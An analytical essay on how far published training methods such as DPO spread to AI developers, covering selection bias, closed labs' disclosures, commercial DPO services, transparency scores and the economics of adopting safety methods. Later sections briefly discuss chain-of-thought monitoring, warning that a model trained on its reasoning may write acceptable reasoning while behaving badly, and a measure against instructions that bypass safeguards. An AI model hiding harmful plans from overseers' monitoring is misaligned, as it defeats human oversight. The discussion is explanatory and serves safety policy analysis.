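DPO attracts attention as a test of publication because it spread, and choosing a case for that reason overstates what publication usually achieves. Suppose researchers publish 200 training methods with code in one year, and large developers adopt four of them, all after reading the papers. Someone who studied any one of the four would find that publication had worked, even though developers had adopted only 2% of the published methods.

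Real figures are harder to get, but Li's list of 20 losses offers a rough indication, since only the original DPO became a full training stage at several major developers. The list is a poor sample, though. It makes publication look more effective than it is by leaving out methods too obscure for Li to include. There is also a bias in the other direction, because 19 of the 20 entries appeared after DPO had filled the need. The variants also depended on DPO's success, because few people would have tried to improve a method that nobody used.

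The same selection affects the estimate of speed. DPO went from paper to well-known model in five months, but DPO is a method that caught on. If a method had needed three years of trial and error, researchers might have lost interest before anyone got it to work, and it would never have entered the comparison.

A fairer test would choose the methods before checking whether they spread. A researcher could list every post-training paper that appeared with code at NeurIPS in 2023 and check, two years later, which methods were mentioned in developers' technical reports. The count would still miss methods that companies used without saying so, and the researcher would have to separate papers that nobody noticed from those that developers tried and rejected. DPO would be one entry on that list. Its history can show that a published method can reach large developers, but not how often this happens.

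## What the case shows about closed labs and safety methods

Hugging Face, the Allen Institute and Meta are easy to study because they described how they trained their models. Closed labs mostly don't, so the history of DPO is least informative about some of the companies with the most capable models. In November 2023, Lambert knew of no DPO-trained model behind a commercial interface, and he wrote in Interconnects that many experts saw a basic problem with the method. DPO learns the reward and improves the model in a single step, which they thought conflicted with how RLHF works at large scale. A closed lab with a working PPO system therefore had some reason to keep it.

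Companies have disclosed more since then, but not always about their own models. A company may train its main models with DPO, sell DPO as a service to customers who want to adapt a model, or study it in a research paper. Selling or studying DPO doesn't show that a company trains its main models with it.

### Amazon's Nova models

Amazon's (2025) technical report on its Nova family contains the clearest statement about a closed lab's own models. Amazon trained Nova Pro, Lite and Micro with SFT, trained reward models on human preferences, and then trained the Nova models on preferences "via methods like" DPO and PPO. Amazon sells access to them through its cloud service, so they are the kind of model Lambert had not heard of in 2023.

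None of DPO's authors is known to have worked at Amazon, so publication is a more likely explanation for its use there than at Google or OpenAI, where some of them have worked. But Amazon doesn't specify whether it used both methods on all three models, or how much DPO contributed.

Amazon was also not clearly at the frontier. It reported that Nova Pro answered 46.9% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 58.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company that is catching up may be more willing to use published methods than one that is ahead.

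Amazon repeated the claim in a submission to researchers who grade companies on openness, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) as the *Amazon Transparency Report*. The submission lists DPO and PPO under "reward modeling", although DPO needs no separate reward model, so it is better evidence that Amazon used both methods than of how it used them. Amazon declined to reveal its list of datasets or how much computation it used. Naming DPO gave competitors little advantage, since they already knew about the method.

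### DPO as a customer service

OpenAI has sold DPO since 17 December 2024, when it announced Preference Fine-Tuning for GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024). Customers upload preference pairs and pay the same price per training token as for SFT. OpenAI recommended the service for subjective matters such as tone, style and creativity. Rogo AI, an early customer, used it for a financial analysts' assistant, whose score on Rogo's own test rose from 75% with the base model to over 80%.

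Other large companies offer similar services. Microsoft (2024) put DPO on its Azure cloud for the same OpenAI model, at the same price as SFT. Google says in a forum post, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, that its service uses DPO. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers train Nova models with either DPO or PPO.

Some details of these services resemble those in the Stanford paper. Microsoft gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for $\beta$, and those endpoints are the two values used in the DPO paper. Google and OpenAI advise customers to run SFT on the preferred answers before DPO, and Microsoft says this is sometimes necessary when the answers are too unlike what the model would write. The Stanford group had given much the same advice to developers using other people's preference data. The companies probably took these details from the paper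 or from something based on it, although OpenAI and Google may also have asked DPO authors on their staff.

The services are good evidence that the method reached frontier labs' products, but weak evidence about how those labs train their own models. A customer may have a few thousand preference pairs and no reinforcement learning system, much like a small developer in 2023, whereas OpenAI has the resources to use a more demanding method. The training can differ too. Training a flagship model usually changes all its parameters, but Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* lists a choice of sizes for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a customer can train while the rest of the model stays fixed.

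OpenAI is closing its DPO service. New customers can't use it, and eligible existing ones can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027. The company is winding down its whole fine-tuning platform, so the closure isn't evidence that it has rejected DPO in particular.

Research papers are even weaker evidence that a lab uses a method. In a 2023 critique quoted in Interconnects, Google DeepMind researchers wrote that RLHF rests on two approximations. RLHF treats comparisons between answers as if they came from a score for each answer, and it assumes that a reward model will judge new kinds of answers correctly. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first. Researchers could work this out whether or not anyone at Google planned to train Gemini with DPO.

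### How much silence reveals

For most closed labs, the available descriptions of training are too general to identify the algorithm. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* includes Google's statement that Gemini's post-training used human preference data, which fits DPO and PPO equally well. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic on its use of data from labelling services and paid contractors. These workers could have written example answers, compared pairs of answers, or both.

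OpenAI discloses little about its training stages. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company zero both for describing the stages of o3's training and for explaining each stage's objective. OpenAI does say it trained the o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A smaller DPO stage could have come before or after this stage.

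Apple describes its models in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) and gives app developers access to the one that runs on its devices. Neither the report's existence nor this access shows that Apple uses DPO. xAI scored 14 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), tying with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score among the 13 companies.

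The table separates what companies have confirmed about their own models from what they sell. "Not established" means that the sources discussed here don't settle the matter, not that the answer is "no".

| Company | DPO in its own flagship models | DPO for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, along with PPO | Yes, for Nova |
| OpenAI | Not established | Since December 2024, now closing |
| Google | Not established | Yes, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite |
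| Microsoft | Not established | Yes, for OpenAI's models |
| Anthropic | Not established | Not established |
| Apple | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | Not established | Not established |

A lab's silence about DPO is strong evidence that it doesn't use the method only if the lab would normally have mentioned it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab trains with DPO. If a lab that used DPO would say so nine times out of ten, silence lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would say so only one time in ten, silence lowers the chance to about 47%. The absence of a DPO stage from the Allen Institute's documentation would therefore be informative, but its absence from OpenAI's is very weak evidence.

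Even developers that once described their training in detail now disclose less. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, probably in part because the researchers had made several questions harder. But Mistral AI and Meta, two of the best-documented users of DPO, lost 37 and 29 points, much more than most of the others. Meta published a full account of Llama 3 but, according to Stanford (2025), no technical report for Llama 4. DPO use may therefore appear to have declined since 2024 partly because companies are publishing less.

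*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also had trouble getting answers. Only 30% of the 23 companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. For six of the 13 companies scored, including Anthropic and xAI, its researchers had to gather the information themselves. Stanford HAI's leaders complain that Google DeepMind no longer publishes the technical details of its leading models.

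DPO may have spread further than is publicly known, and the known adopters are an unrepresentative group. Companies that publish their methods tend to employ people who read and discuss research, so they may be unusually good at learning from papers. Closed labs may therefore not have adopted DPO at the same rate.

### Why DPO had a commercial appeal

Some people care about how training methods spread because they want safety research to reach the companies building advanced AI. Developers had business reasons to adopt DPO that don't apply to many safety methods, so its success may not mean those methods will spread too, even though DPO belongs to a field often called alignment.

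DPO reduced the computation needed for preference training, and it made models more helpful than SFT alone did. Microsoft promoted it to customers as faster than RLHF and less demanding of computation. Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr to be helpful and left the prevention of harmful text and illegal advice to later work, partly because suitable training examples were harder to generate with other companies' public models.

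DPO can make a model safer if the preference pairs favour safe answers, and Amazon says it used preference training for "quality and responsibility". With other pairs, the same loss can teach a model to comply with dangerous requests. OpenAI evidently considered harmful results possible, since after a customer's training run it tests the new model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers fail in any category.

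A simple model shows why a method that only reduces risk has a harder path. Let $V$ be the value of a better product, $S$ the savings from cheaper training, $R$ the expected harm that the method prevents and $C$ the cost of using it, including any loss of performance. The developer would itself bear only a share $a$ of the harm, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. If it considers only its own interests, it adopts the method when

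$$V+S+aR>C.$$

For DPO, $V$ and $S$ were large enough that a developer could adopt it without caring about $R$. For a method that only reduces risk, $V$ and $S$ are zero, so the developer's only benefit is $aR$. Suppose such a method costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear a tenth. The developer would have to spend $2 million to avoid $1 million of expected harm, so it would not adopt the method, even though society would be $8 million better off. If a law made the developer liable for half the harm, adopting the method would save it money.

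Developers don't always calculate so narrowly, and $a$ can be large when a failure would cause a public scandal. OpenAI says it changed o3's post-training so that the model refuses high-risk biological requests, and built a monitor to detect dangerous biological conversations. Neither measure makes the product more useful to ordinary customers, and both can wrongly block harmless requests. So developers may adopt a safety method that has no direct commercial benefit, but they need another motive, such as fear of blame or the company's own principles.

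### Two safety measures in use

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy and Anthropic's restraint about chains of thought are useful comparisons, because both companies have said that they use them.

OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It trains a model to rank instructions by where they come from. The AI company's rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. OpenAI says in its o3 system card, as quoted by Stanford CRFM, that it taught o3 this hierarchy to deal with developer messages that could bypass its safeguards.

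The instruction hierarchy makes models harder to misuse, but it also has commercial value. A bank that runs a customer-service assistant doesn't want customers to override the bank's instructions by typing new ones. OpenAI also invented the hierarchy itself, so its use in o3 doesn't show whether a lab would adopt a safety method from outside.

Anthropic's practice is closer to a pure safety measure. In a correction to its Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic (2025) stated that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought, which researchers can read for signs that a model is planning something harmful. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while still behaving badly, and researchers would lose a source of warning. By refraining, Anthropic gives up a possible way to improve the model's reasoning.

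Keeping chains of thought away from grading pressure has proved hard. *Anthropic Risk Report* (TheZvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's own August 2026 report, lists among the problems it covers that chains of thought were exposed to this pressure "quite a lot". This can happen through a mistake in a large training system or because a company decides to put performance first. Announcing a safety practice therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it consistently.

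These cases fit the idea that commercial value helps adoption, since the hierarchy has an obvious use in products and the more purely protective practice has had lapses. But two examples can't establish a pattern, and neither is a strong test. Avoiding one kind of training requires no new software and possibly little sacrifice, and Anthropic presents itself as especially concerned with safety. A better test would be a costly method with no commercial benefit that university researchers invented and several competing labs later confirmed using.

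Testing whether publication spreads a safety method might be easier than testing this for DPO, because companies like to publicize their safety work. OpenAI, for example, disclosed the instruction hierarchy but revealed almost nothing about o3's training stages. A lab's silence about a well-known safety method is therefore somewhat more informative than its silence about DPO. Outsiders would still have to check how widely and how well the lab applied the method.

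### Use by industry as a measure of research

So far, the measure of DPO's success has been whether developers use it. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Colin Raffel (2026), an academic machine-learning researcher, objects to judging academic work this way. He was responding to colleagues who despaired after hearing industry staff dismiss university research as irrelevant.

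Raffel accepts some of the facts behind such remarks. Methods that help small models often stop helping large ones, and many fail when reimplemented in a different system. He cites his own study from five years earlier, where most proposed improvements to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, brought no benefit in a new implementation. But most researchers and practitioners work at fairly small scales, so a method that reliably helps them is useful even if no frontier lab wants it. By that standard, DPO would have been worthwhile even if only Hugging Face and similar small teams had used it.

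More fundamentally, he objects to the idea that academic research should serve companies at all. Some of his lab's work aimed to let scattered communities build powerful models together without a large corporation. He now also works on the risks of AI, and says that such research is often "directionally opposed to industry". He does not mind academics wanting to improve frontier models, but rejects the assumption that all academics share that goal.

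Raffel is persuasive about the worth of academic work in general, but some safety methods reduce risk only if developers use them. If a university group invents a way to stop models from deceiving their overseers, the danger from a frontier model remains until the company training it applies the method or something equivalent. Raffel could agree, because the number of developers using a method measures its effect on the risk rather than the quality of the research, which can be excellent even if no developer uses it.

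Other safety research doesn't depend on developers' cooperation. Academics may discover that a safeguard fails, build a test that outsiders can run, or estimate how likely an accident is. Journalists, customers and governments can act on such findings even against the company's wishes, and a regulator can require a protective method that no developer would have chosen. Such research might have its greatest effect through a law. Searching companies' training reports for the method's name, which works well for DPO, would miss that effect.
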